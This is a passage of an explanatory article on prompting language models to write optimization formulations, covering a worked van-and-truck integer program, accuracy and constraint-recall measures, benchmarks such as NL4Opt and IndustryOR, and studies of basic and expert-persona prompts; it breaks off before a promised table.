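# Prompting language models for mathematical modelling: six styles compared

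## From a word problem to a mathematical program, and how the result is marked

Optimization modelling turns a practical decision into mathematics that a computer can solve. An airline that assigns aircraft to routes, or a factory that plans a week of production, has quantities to choose, a cost or profit to improve, and rules to obey. Specialists in operations research, the study of such decisions, write these down as a mathematical program, and software called a solver then searches for the best plan. Writing the program takes training. In a 2023 survey of people who use Gurobi, a commercial solver, 81% held advanced degrees, according to *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

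A large language model can do some of that writing. The user supplies the problem in ordinary words with an instruction, the prompt, and the model returns a formulation: the decision variables, the objective function and the constraints. Different prompts can produce different formulations from the same model, so comparing prompts requires a way to mark the results. The obvious method, solving the formulation and checking the answer, misses some errors.

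Six styles of prompt recur in this work, and *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) tests all six on the same problems. A basic prompt asks directly for the formulation, with no role, reasoning method or staging. An expert persona prompt tells the model to answer as a specialist, such as an optimization expert. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. Program-of-thought prompting asks for that reasoning as a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. Self-consistency samples several independent answers to the same question and keeps the most frequent. Modular prompting splits the task into stages, such as variables, objective and constraints, and gives each stage its own prompt.

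Any of these can be zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt, or few-shot, with a few. Results also depend on the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score z and picks one with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked at T = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1. Refai and Ahmed report a temperature of 0.1, at which a repeated prompt should produce nearly the same text. *Chain-of-Experts* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 0.7 and averaged five runs.

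The kind of model also matters, because a reasoning model is trained to reason at length before answering, without being told to. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example. Even a basic prompt leads such a model to do much of the reasoning that chain-of-thought prompting is meant to produce.

### The van-and-truck example

This invented transport problem has all the parts of a formulation. A firm must move at least 260 boxes. A van carries 40 boxes and costs 90, and a truck carries 100 boxes and costs 200. The firm has plenty of vans but only 2 trucks. It wants the cheapest mix of the two.

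The decision variables are the quantities the firm controls: v, the number of vans, and t, the number of trucks. The objective function is the total cost. The constraints are the rules a plan must satisfy.

```
minimize     90v + 200t
subject to   40v + 100t ≥ 260      (boxes)
             t ≤ 2                 (trucks available)
             v, t whole numbers, 0 or more
```

Solving an optimization problem means finding the x that minimizes f(x) subject to inequalities gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and equalities hⱼ(x) = 0. The problem is a linear program when all these functions are linear, so that each variable appears only multiplied by a fixed number, and the variables may take fractional values. If the functions are linear but every variable must be a whole number, it is an integer linear program. If only some variables must be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer linear program. The van-and-truck example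 is an integer linear program because vans and trucks can only be hired in whole numbers.

A solver, such as Gurobi, finds the best values of the variables in a formulation. Linear programs are comparatively easy to solve because their constraints define a region with flat sides, and an optimum, if there is one, can normally be found at a corner. This shortcut is no longer reliable when variables must be whole numbers, so solvers commonly use branch and bound.

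The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and finds that the cheapest plan is 2 trucks and 1.5 vans, at 535. Since 1.5 vans is impossible, the solver splits the problem into two branches, one with at most 1 van and one with at least 2. The first branch has no acceptable plan, because 1 van and 2 trucks carry only 240 boxes. In the second, the cheapest fractional plan is 2 vans and 1.8 trucks, at 540, so the solver splits again on the number of trucks. With at most 1 truck, the best plan is 1 truck and 4 vans, at 560. With 2 trucks, the best plan uses 2 vans, at 580. Both plans use whole numbers and no branches remain, so the optimum is 560.

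That guarantee covers only the formulation. The solver has shown that no cheaper plan satisfies the constraints it received. It does not have the firm's original description, so it cannot detect a missing constraint.

The formulation above has its numbers built in. In their survey, Xiao and colleagues call this a concrete model and contrast it with an abstract one, which has symbols in place of the numbers (a cost and a capacity for each vehicle type, a total demand) and reads the data separately. Industry mostly uses abstract models because the same formulation has to work for next week's orders too, so one that gives the right answer only on today's numbers is of limited use.

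### What errors do to the optimum

Suppose a language model writes everything correctly but leaves out the truck limit. The solver may now use three trucks, but three trucks cost 600. The cheapest plan is still 1 truck and 4 vans at 560, so the answer is right even though the formulation is wrong.

Suppose instead that the model keeps the truck limit but allows fractions. The solver returns 535, which is 25 (4.5%) below the true optimum. A dispatcher who rounds the 1.5 vans up to 2 will pay 580, 20 more than necessary. *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling*, the 2024 paper that introduced the Mamo benchmark, lists failure to recognize whether a variable is whole or continuous among the most common modelling errors. The paper covers differential equations as well as optimization.

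If the price of a truck falls to 150, the correct formulation gives 2 trucks and 2 vans, at a cost of 480. The formulation without the truck limit gives 3 trucks, at a cost of 450, but only 2 trucks are available. That formulation was already wrong at the old price, but the error did not show in the answer until the price changed.

| Formulation | Optimum, truck at 200 | Gap | Optimum, truck at 150 | Gap |
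|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 560 | 0 | 480 | 0 |
| No truck limit | 560 | 0 | 450 | 6.25% |
| Fractions allowed | 535 | 4.5% | 435 | 9.4% |

A constraint changes the optimum only when it rules out a plan that would otherwise be optimal, which depends on the numbers. The error of allowing fractions can go unnoticed for the same reason. With 240 boxes to move and the price of a truck back at 200, the cheapest plan with fractions allowed is 2 trucks and 1 van, at 490, which is also the cheapest plan using whole vehicles.

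Omitting a constraint also shifts the answer in a known direction, if it changes the answer at all. Every permitted plan stays permitted and others may be added, so in a minimization the lowest cost can stay the same or fall, but never rise.

### The measures

Most studies report solution accuracy, the share of problems on which the solver's optimal value matches a reference value:

solution accuracy = problems with the right optimal value ÷ all problems

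*OptSkills* (2026) calls the same score execution accuracy. The match allows for rounding. In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) set an absolute tolerance of 0.01 and a relative one of 0.0001. Even with this allowance, 535 in place of 560 counts as wrong, and 560 from the formulation without a truck limit counts as right. *ORGEval* (2025) objects that the score rests on a single set of data, while a correct formulation should be correct for every set. Using several sets partly remedies this. In our example, a second case with trucks at 150 would have caught the missing limit. In *Chain-of-Experts*, Xiao and colleagues attached at least five test cases to each problem in their benchmark and required the generated code to pass them.

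The optimality gap replaces right-or-wrong with a distance:

optimality gap = |true optimum − objective value obtained| ÷ |true optimum|

For the fractional plan this is 25 ÷ 560, or 4.5%. The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so a workable plan that costs 30 too much gets the same mark as an impossible plan that costs 30 too little. A small gap is also not evidence of a small mistake, since leaving out the truck limit gives a gap of zero at one price and 6.25% at another.

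Before any of this, the code has to run. The compilation rate is the share of generated programs that the solver accepts without syntax errors:

compilation rate = programs accepted ÷ programs generated

Some studies report the complement, the compile error rate, and separately count programs that start and then crash. All the versions in the table would compile. Running the code exposes syntax errors, but it doesn't detect a formulation that runs and describes a different problem. This matters because most failures no longer arise in coding. *COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which incomplete formulations, wrong variables or constraints, and misstated objectives account for 50–70% of failures.

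The remaining measures look inside the formulation and compare it, part by part, with a reference that an expert has written. For constraints, let TP be the number that appear in both, FN the number that only the reference has, and FP the number that only the model wrote. Then:

constraint recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

constraint precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

If the model leaves the truck limit out of the van-and-truck formulation, and "whole numbers, 0 or more" counts as part of the definition of the variables, the model has written one of the reference's two constraints. Constraint recall is then 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 and constraint precision is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. Variable recall and variable precision use the same formulas with variables in place of constraints, and here both equal 2 ÷ 2 = 1. Of the measures so far, only constraint recall shows the error at the original prices.

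These scores depend on how the marker counts constraints. If the reference lists "whole numbers, 0 or more" as a separate constraint, and the model wrote it too, recall becomes 2 ÷ 3. If the model writes non-negativity on a separate line but the reference leaves it implicit, the model's precision falls even though the addition is harmless.

Equivalent formulations cause a deeper problem. One could use a yes-or-no variable for each of the two trucks and drop the constraint t ≤ 2, since two such variables cannot add up to more than two. This formulation is correct, but a marker who matches strictly would find only one of the reference's two variables, v, and would find the truck limit missing.

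Recall and precision treat a constraint as present or absent, and a constraint can be present with a wrong number in it. Constraint root mean squared error (constraint RMSE) is meant to catch this. The marker plugs the same values of the variables into the reference constraint and the model's version and measures how far apart the results are:

constraint RMSE = √[ Σₖ Σᵢ (fₖ(xᵢ) − gₖ(xᵢ))² ÷ (m × n) ]

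Here fₖ is the reference version of constraint k, gₖ the model's version, m the number of matched constraints and n the number of sample points xᵢ. Refai and Ahmed draw 100 random points per problem. If the model's version wrongly sets the truck's capacity to 110, the two versions of the box constraint differ by 10t, so at sample points with 0, 1 and 2 trucks the differences are 0, 10 and 20, and the RMSE is about 12.9.

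This measure covers only matched constraints, so the formulation without a truck limit gets a perfect score of 0. It also depends on scale. Dividing the box constraint by 20 gives 2v + 5t ≥ 13, which permits the same plans, but the measured error is large unless the marker first puts both versions on a common scale. Objective RMSE compares objective functions in the same way.

### How often a right optimum hides a wrong formulation

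The missing truck limit is an invented example, but real cases are easy to find. Refai and Ahmed describe an aircraft assignment problem on which a model reached a gap of 0 with only two of the four reference constraints.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, measured how often an altered formulation still gives the right optimal value by deliberately introducing errors into 326 correct formulations of short word problems. When they deleted a single constraint, the optimal value stayed the same in 42% of 846 cases. Across eight kinds of error, including reversed inequalities and swapped numbers, 23.8% of 5,545 altered formulations still gave the right value.

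Expert reviews can find modelling errors in answers that look right. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had specialists check the formulation and code together in 13 models' output on 484 problems. Among outputs with the right optimal value, the share with a modelling error ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B, a small model trained specifically for optimization. ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B matched the reference value on 73.1% of the problems but was fully correct on 50.4%.

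Wu and colleagues found this much less often. Of the 359 numerically correct answers they reviewed from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 4 (1.1%) came from unfaithful formulations or code. One closely resembles the van-and-truck case. The model omitted the requirement for at least 5 large boxes, but its answer was still correct because the best plan used 6.

These rates are compatible. About two in five deletions go unnoticed, but a strong model makes few errors, so few of its right answers have an underlying error. In the *OptArgus* counts, 5.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's matching answers had one, and those 21 cases made up 23% of all its faulty outputs. Newer models seem to produce such answers less often, though the two groups of reviewers may have defined errors differently.

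The second figure complicates a comparison of prompts. If a prompt helps the model find constraints it would otherwise have missed, solution accuracy will not reflect part of the improvement, because some of those constraints make no difference on the test data.

Changing the data in a problem can reveal some errors that leave the optimal value unchanged. Li and Hai built a set of automatic tests that alter the numbers and check whether the optimum responds as it must. For instance, more capacity can never make the best plan worse. With a reference formulation, the tests found 40.4% of such errors. Without one, they caught no deleted constraints, because they cannot vary a limit that is missing from the formulation, such as the truck limit.

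### The benchmarks

Four collections of problems supply most of the evidence on prompting. One of them, NL4Opt, comes from a competition at NeurIPS 2022. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, 2023) presents the competition as a way to let non-experts use solvers through ordinary language. The collection has 1,101 elementary linear programming problems, 289 of them in the test set. In a typical problem, a theme park must carry at least 300 visitors by scooter (2 people) or rickshaw (3 people), using as few scooters as possible, and rickshaws can make up at most 40% of the vehicles.

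ComplexOR, introduced in *Chain-of-Experts*, is much smaller and less schematic. Its 37 problems come from academic papers, textbooks and industry, and cover supply chains, scheduling and warehouse logistics. Specialists spent nearly a month writing the reference formulations and test cases. Some rules are only implicit in the text. For example, an expert understands "zero lead times" to mean that goods are available as soon as someone orders them, and the language model has to interpret the phrase the same way. The numbers are given separately from the descriptions, so the task is to write an abstract model.

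IndustryOR has 100 practical problems from 13 industries, at three levels of difficulty. They include linear, integer, mixed-integer and nonlinear programs. According to *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026), Mamo's two optimization parts are Easy LP, with 652 problems at high-school level, and Complex LP, with 211 at undergraduate level. Both parts include problems with whole-number variables, despite the "LP" in their names. Another 346 Mamo problems concern differential equations and are not used to test optimization modelling.

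The last column of the table gives the average total number of variables and constraints in formulations generated by a language model, as counted by Xiao and colleagues in their survey. The van-and-truck example has a total of 4.

| Benchmark | Test problems | Type | Variables plus constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | Elementary linear programs | 5.6 |
| ComplexOR | 37 | Expert-written problems, data kept separate | 6.0 |
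| IndustryOR | 100 | Industrial cases of several types | 14.1 |
| Mamo Easy LP | 652 | High-school level | 7.1 |
| Mamo Complex LP | 211 | Undergraduate level | 13.4 |

ComplexOR's figure is probably low because of its format, in which an abstract constraint that holds for every product or every week may count only once.

Scores fall fairly consistently as problems get larger. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) lists best reported accuracies of 97.3% on NL4Opt and 57% on IndustryOR. The IndustryOR figure is out of date. By adding a repair step after the formulation, Wu and colleagues raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 50.6% to 72.3% on the IndustryOR problems they kept. Comparisons across papers are unreliable because some reference answers are wrong and not all papers use the same corrected version. The corrected Mamo Complex LP in *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026), for example, has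 203 problems instead of 211.

The number of problems in a benchmark also limits how precisely it can compare prompts. On ComplexOR, one problem changes the score by 2.7 percentage points. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points on ComplexOR, about 5 on IndustryOR and about 2 on Mamo Easy LP.

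## Basic prompting: asking directly for the formulation

For the van-and-truck example, a basic prompt could read:

```
Write a mathematical program for the problem below. Define the decision
variables, state the objective function and list every constraint.
Output only the formulation.
```

A firm must move at least 260 boxes. A van carries 40 boxes and costs 90.
A truck carries 100 boxes and costs 200. The firm has plenty of vans but
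only 2 trucks. Which mix of vehicles is cheapest?
```

The correct output is the short formulation given earlier, with the definitions of v and t, the cost to minimize, the constraints on boxes and trucks, and the whole-number requirement.

Even this prompt helps with the modelling, because naming the parts of a formulation gives the model a checklist. When the model defines the variables, it can state that vans come in whole numbers. To list every constraint, it has to go back to the text for the truck limit, which is easy to miss. If the prompt only described the problem and asked for the cheapest mix, the model could reply "1 truck and 4 vans, 560". That answer is correct, but the firm would have to ask again whenever the number of boxes changed.

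Published prompts differ widely in how much structure they provide. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for a function that builds and returns a Gurobi model. Such a function has to declare variables, an objective and constraints, so the output format supplies the structure. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) used a much more detailed prompt to produce reference formulations. It asks for the type of problem, the sets and variables, and the constraints that link yes-or-no decisions to quantities, and it gives hints for the travelling salesman problem. Like the prompt above, it ends with an instruction to output only the result.

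### When a direct answer contains reasoning

Researchers also use a basic prompt as the baseline for measuring other styles. The gain from chain-of-thought, for example, is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it. This difference captures the full gain only if the model doesn't reason in writing under the basic prompt. Many models do, some even when told to give only the answer. The baseline then already includes part of the effect, as in a drug trial where some of the control group have taken the drug.

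Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They then tested 29 open-weight (downloadable) models of up to 35 billion parameters in three conditions. The chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The requested condition asked for the final answer without any working. The forced condition used the same request, but they also wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. They repeated every condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that no single wording decided the result.

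When asked for the answer alone, the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 43% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 32% on the logic and language tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. These figures are averages across models, and individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K.

Some long replies only restate the question and contain no reasoning. Ariel and colleagues used a language model to look for reasoning in a sample of 2,525 replies, and checked its judgements against those of two people. They found a reasoning step in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, but in at most 1% of the short ones. So a little over a quarter of all replies to an answer-only request on these two benchmarks contained reasoning.

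The extra writing improved accuracy on MATH-500. The long replies were correct 38.0% of the time, while on the same questions the models scored 17.7% in the forced condition and 46.9% with chain-of-thought.

These figures suggest a simple formula. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its forced accuracy and w its share of long replies. If long replies score about as well as chain-of-thought and short ones about as well as forced answers, then the requested accuracy R is wC + (1 − w)F, and the gain that a researcher measures against it is

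C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, which the researchers ran with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On 398 MATH-500 questions, it replied at length 79% of the time. Chain-of-thought added 2.7 percentage points to its requested accuracy and 16.0 to its forced accuracy. The formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points in requested accuracy, close to the measured 2.7. Anyone who saw only the 2.7-point gain would wrongly conclude that written reasoning hardly helps this model, because it was mostly reasoning already.

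The formula is less accurate on GSM8K. It failed on HotpotQA because the benchmark's answers are often long names, whose length is a poor measure of reasoning.

The choice of baseline also changes comparisons between models. Switching from the requested to the forced baseline reversed which model gained more from chain-of-thought in about one in five pairs. On MATH-500, larger models gained more in 7 of 8 model series under the requested baseline, but in only 4 under the forced one.

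Small changes in the request had large effects on whether the models gave long replies or showed working. When the prompt had no instruction about working, practically every reply on GSM8K was long. When it told the models not to show working "under any circumstances", a third still did. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across the six wordings.

Solved examples suppressed reasoning far more effectively than the strictest instruction. When the prompt included five questions, each followed only by its answer, the share of long replies on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points in the requested condition but rose by 2.9 points in the forced condition, where the models did no reasoning even without the examples. The examples therefore helped somewhat, but losing the reasoning hurt accuracy more.

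None of this holds for every model. Among six larger models in the same study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama replied at length to 41% of GSM8K questions and the largest Mistral to fewer than 1%. The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. The forced baseline comes closer to measuring what reasoning contributes, while the requested baseline measures what a user would gain by changing the prompt.

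### What this implies for "output only the formulation"

Ariel and colleagues did not test formulations, so applying their findings to optimization modelling is an inference. Many modelling prompts end with an instruction to output only the formulation, and some of those that Liu and colleagues used also ban explanations and comments, the only place in a program file where reasoning could go. A model that follows such an instruction can't write "the firm can't hire half a truck, so t must be whole" before giving its formulation, but the instruction has little effect on a model that ignores it. A comparison between a basic and a chain-of-thought prompt could then show a large gain for the first model and a small one for the second, even if reasoning is equally useful to both. Few-shot prompts whose examples contain only finished formulations probably have the same effect, and perhaps a stronger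 one.

The effect may be weaker than in arithmetic, because a single number leaves no room for intermediate work, while a language model writes a formulation in steps and has already defined the variables when it reaches the constraints. The 16-token limit can't be used here, since even the van-and-truck formulation is longer. To measure reasoning in direct replies, a researcher would have to look for text outside the formulation instead of counting tokens.

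An instruction about the output controls only a reasoning model's visible reply, because the model reasons before writing it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 used a median of 748 output tokens per task, with a median of zero recorded as reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 Flash used a median of 11,327, nearly all of it reasoning. Providers count tokens differently, and a recorded zero doesn't prove that the model did no hidden reasoning. Still, the basic prompt clearly led to very different amounts of work, and the two models had almost the same accuracy.

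### What direct requests achieve

Li and colleagues tested the 11 models on EfficientOpt, a set of 561 tasks adapted from Mamo and another collection, OptMATH. The prompt gives the description and the names of the data fields, but the program receives the full data only when it runs, so the model has to write an abstract formulation. An answer counts as correct if the solver reports an optimum and its value matches the reference to about one part in a million. Of the 6,171 attempts, 69.1% were correct.

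The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns compare the solving time of each model's program with that of two reference programs for the same task, one conventional and one written by experts. These columns cover only tasks that the model got right. A figure below 1 means the model's program was faster.

| Model | Correct | Median output tokens | Time against conventional | Time against expert |
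|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6,715 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.7% | 1,431 | 0.58 | 1.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 748 | 0.46 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 78.6% | 11,327 | 0.49 | 1.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.2% | 11,680 | 0.55 | 1.79 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55.8% | 8,248 | 0.66 | 2.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.1% | 1,135 | 0.52 | 1.83 |

Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably underestimate what a direct request can now achieve. They also vary by type of problem. Across all 11 models, accuracy was 93.9% on tasks that split into independent parts, but 27.3% on five tasks that call for column generation, a method that adds variables while the solver runs.

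Most failures (82%) were visible because the program crashed, the model produced no usable code, or the solver stopped without an optimum. Some of these are surely modelling errors too, since contradictory constraints make a problem unsolvable. A user would miss the errors in the 338 programs that reached an optimum with the wrong value, which were 7.3% of all programs that reached one.

Fine-tuning for optimization did not make up for a weaker model. The best of five fine-tuned models, OptMATH with 32 billion parameters, solved 24.4% of the same tasks, although its programs ran under a tight memory limit.

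Liu and colleagues report lower results for direct prompting, on a more lenient scale. Their score is 1 minus the optimality gap, with a minimum of 0, and a program that doesn't run gets 0. On the van-and-truck example, the formulation that allows fractions would score 0.955 and the one without a truck limit would score 1. When the description contained all the numbers, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.65 on textbook problems from the NLP4LP collection, 0.75 on Mamo Easy LP and 0.74 on Mamo Complex LP. The averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 when the data was in separate tables and the model had to calculate some of the numbers first. In our example, that would mean giving a van's hire fee and fuel cost instead of the total of 90.

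The same model does worse here than on EfficientOpt, even though EfficientOpt's tasks are generally larger, and the output language is a likely reason. Liu and colleagues asked for AMPL, a modelling language, with the formulation in one file and the data in another, and the names in the two files have to match. If one file has `truck_limit` and the other `max_trucks`, the program fails and scores 0 even if the mathematics is right. Across all the models and methods in their study, only 51% of programs compiled when the numbers were in the description, and 23% gave exactly the right value. GPT-4o's formulations for the NLP4LP problems had almost the right numbers of variables, constraints and other parts, but their average score was 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0 on all three collections, more plausibly because of a formatting fault than an inability to model.

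The same results give a rough test of whether naming the parts of a formulation helps. One of the methods has GPT-4o-mini write the formulation in five named elements: sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints. When the description contained all the numbers, this raised the model's score on Mamo Complex LP from 0.13 to 0.35, but lowered it on Mamo Easy LP from 0.87 to 0.63 and on NLP4LP from 0.82 to 0.19. When the data was in tables, it helped on both parts of Mamo and made no difference on NLP4LP. The scores come from a 15% sample, or about 40 NLP4LP problems and 32 from Mamo Complex LP. They don't show that naming the elements reliably helps, and execution failures may explain much of the difference in scores.

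### Correct formulations that take longer to solve

Accuracy scores count all correct formulations equally, but a solver may need seconds for one and an hour for another. To study this, Li and colleagues catalogued 50 techniques that experts use to make problems easier to solve, and built a system called OptDachshund that redesigns existing problems so that one of them applies. Each task comes with a conventional program and an expert one that uses the technique. For every model, the correct programs were faster overall than the conventional ones, but most were slower than the expert ones.

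An addition to the van-and-truck example shows how this can happen. Suppose the firm needs a permit to use trucks, and one permit, at 40, covers both. Let y be 1 if the firm buys the permit and 0 if not. The objective becomes 90v + 200t + 40y, and a new constraint ties the trucks to the permit:

t ≤ M × y

The constraint rules out trucks when y = 0 and should have no effect when y = 1, so any M of at least 2 is correct. Modellers call this a big-M constraint, and might choose a large number such as 100 to be safe. M = 2 and M = 100 allow exactly the same plans, and the optimum with either is 1 truck, 4 vans and the permit, at 600.

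The two versions differ in the solver's first step, which allows fractions. With M = 2, using 2 trucks requires a whole permit, and the cheapest fractional plan costs 575. With M = 100, 2 trucks need only 0.02 of a permit, which costs 0.8, and the cheapest fractional plan costs 535.8, a much poorer estimate of the true cost.

The poorer estimate makes the solver do extra work. Suppose it splits first on vans, then on trucks, then on the permit. In the branch with 2 trucks, M = 2 gives a complete plan at 620, so the solver is finished with that branch. With M = 100, the same branch gives 580.8 and a small fraction of a permit. Since 580.8 is less than 600, the solver can't rule the branch out and has to split it again. The full search takes 9 subproblems with M = 2 and 11 with M = 100.

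A modern solver would probably correct such an obvious constant by itself. In a problem with thousands of these choices, it may fail to, and every needless split can lead to more. In one benchmark task, which assigns departments to cities, GPT-5.5 used 5,472 yes-or-no variables and the expert used 288. Both programs reached the same optimum, but the solver took 3,693 seconds to solve GPT-5.5's and 21 seconds to solve the expert's.

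The size of a formulation is a poor guide to how long it takes to solve. Li and colleagues found 735 correct programs that were smaller than the expert's in at least one respect (variables, linear constraints or non-zero coefficients) and larger in none. The solver took longer on 61% of them than on the expert's programs.

For each model, the slowest tenth of programs used between 68% and 76% of the total solving time. The benchmark favours the expert by design, because its authors know an applicable technique for every task. The gap may be smaller on ordinary problems.

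Asking for speed does not reliably solve the problem. Some of the study's prompts already included a general instruction to be efficient, and Li and colleagues cite experiments in which such requests brought small or inconsistent improvements and sometimes made the answers wrong.

Slow solving matters more when a firm will use the program often. In 56% of the correct runs, the language model took longer to write the program than the computer took to build and solve it, so for a single decision, writing is often the slower step. A firm that plans its deliveries every night needs the program written only once, but has to wait for it to be solved every night.

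## Expert-persona prompting: telling the model to answer as a specialist

In its shortest form, an expert-persona prompt is the basic prompt with one line added at the top:

```
You are an expert in optimization modelling.
```

The persona line contains no facts about boxes, vans or trucks, so it can improve the formulation only by changing how the model uses the problem text and its knowledge from training.

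### From one line to a biography

Two papers from 2023 made the persona line much longer. The models they tested are now far out of date, but the techniques are still used.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had the model write the expert's biography. They showed GPT-3.5 three instructions, each with a description of the ideal person to answer it, and asked for a similar description for a new instruction. For a request to explain the structure of an atom, it wrote a long paragraph about a physicist who knows the subatomic particles and the forces between them. They then gave GPT-3.5 this paragraph with the original request. For the van-and-truck example, the biography might describe an operations researcher who has planned vehicle fleets for years and always checks the limits on resources.

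GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the expert answers in 48.5% of 500 comparisons and the ordinary answers in 23%. However, the expert answers were longer (138 words on average, versus 108), and Xu and colleagues did not measure accuracy. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports an average accuracy gain of 1% on a set of reasoning benchmarks, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

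In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) assigned the role through a short conversation. The user tells the model that it is an excellent mathematics teacher and that the user is one of its students, and the model accepts the role in its own words. The researchers sampled several of these replies, chose the most immersive one, and placed the whole exchange before every question. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, ChatGPT scored 53.5% with no role, 57.1% with a one-line role and 63.8% with the full exchange.

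### How a role could change the output

A language model continues a text in a way that fits what came before. If the prompt mentions an optimization expert, a fitting continuation looks like an expert's work, with the usual notation, layout and habits. On this account, the role makes some of the model's existing knowledge more likely to appear but adds no new knowledge.

Expert roles seem to affect the style of answers to open-ended questions more than their accuracy. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and had another language model score each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities. With roles chosen to suit each question, depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers also became longer and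 used more specialist terms. Because the judge was a language model, it may have scored some answers as deeper merely because of their terminology.

These changes are larger than those usually caused by rewording a prompt. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases on every model and dataset.

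A second explanation is that a role makes the model write out its reasoning. Kong and colleagues proposed this after a test in which ChatGPT had to join the last letters of several words. It usually answered at once and scored 23.8% without a role, but worked through the words one by one and scored 84.2% when told to act as a teacher. Some roles that have little to do with algebra also helped on AQuA. ChatGPT scored 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer, compared with 53.5% with no role, so expertise can't explain those gains.

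If the second explanation is right, a persona is less useful for a model that already reasons in writing under a basic prompt, as many models do. A fair test of expertise would then need to compare the persona prompt against both a bare question and an instruction to reason step by step.

### Conventions and facts

The description of the van-and-truck problem omits the fact that the firm can't hire half a van. A specialist adds this by convention, because published formulations include the domain of every variable (the values it may take). A model that answers in the same style is more likely to write "v, t whole numbers, 0 or more". If it would otherwise have allowed fractions, the expert role corrects the optimum from 535 to 560.

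Suppose the model misreads "only 2 trucks" as "exactly 2 trucks" and writes t = 2 instead of t ≤ 2. The solver then returns 2 trucks and 2 vans at a cost of 580, which is 3.6% too high. This formulation would be correct for a firm that had to use both trucks, so the model can't find the mistake from its knowledge of optimization. It can correct the mistake only by rereading the problem.

Forgotten conditions fall between these cases. An expert's habit of checking resource limits could lead the model to reread the text and find the truck limit. It could also lead the model to invent a limit. If the model assumes that the firm has only four drivers, it rules out the best plan, which needs five vehicles. Constraint recall would stay at 1, but constraint precision would fall.

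When the user already knows about a convention, a direct instruction such as "State whether each variable must be a whole number" seems better than "You are an expert", which leaves the model to infer what the user wants. A role could be more useful for conventions the user doesn't know about, such as what "zero lead times" means in an inventory problem.

### Gains and losses on the same model

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, wrote twelve personas and tested them on six models of modest size. Eight personas were experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, and four were defined by behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor. They wrote each persona in three lengths, from about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician") to about 150.

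On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. The researchers suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

Expert personas had mixed effects on MT-Bench, which has ten two-part questions in each of eight categories and uses a judge model to score answers from 1 to 10. Long personas lowered the score by 0.65 in coding and 0.10 in mathematics, and raised it by 0.65 in extraction (pulling specified information out of a text) and 0.60 in science and engineering. On a mathematics question about the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, a model answered correctly without a persona but miscounted the outcomes with a mathematician persona, the long version of which describes someone who double-checks every arithmetic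 operation.

A modelling task combines several of these skills. Finding the truck limit in the description resembles extraction, where the persona raised the score, and writing the solver program is coding, where the persona lowered it. The scores are not precise enough to show which effect would be larger. Each category has only ten questions, and the reported uncertainty is often around 0.4 points and reaches 1.0 for coding, so the small drop in mathematics means very little.

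Some of these headline figures match the full results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so they may not be averages across all six. Its coding score fell by 0.65 and its science and engineering score rose by 0.60, but its extraction score rose by only 0.20. The table shows the five models with full results, each with the persona that matches the subject of the question. The last two are reasoning-distilled models, trained on the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

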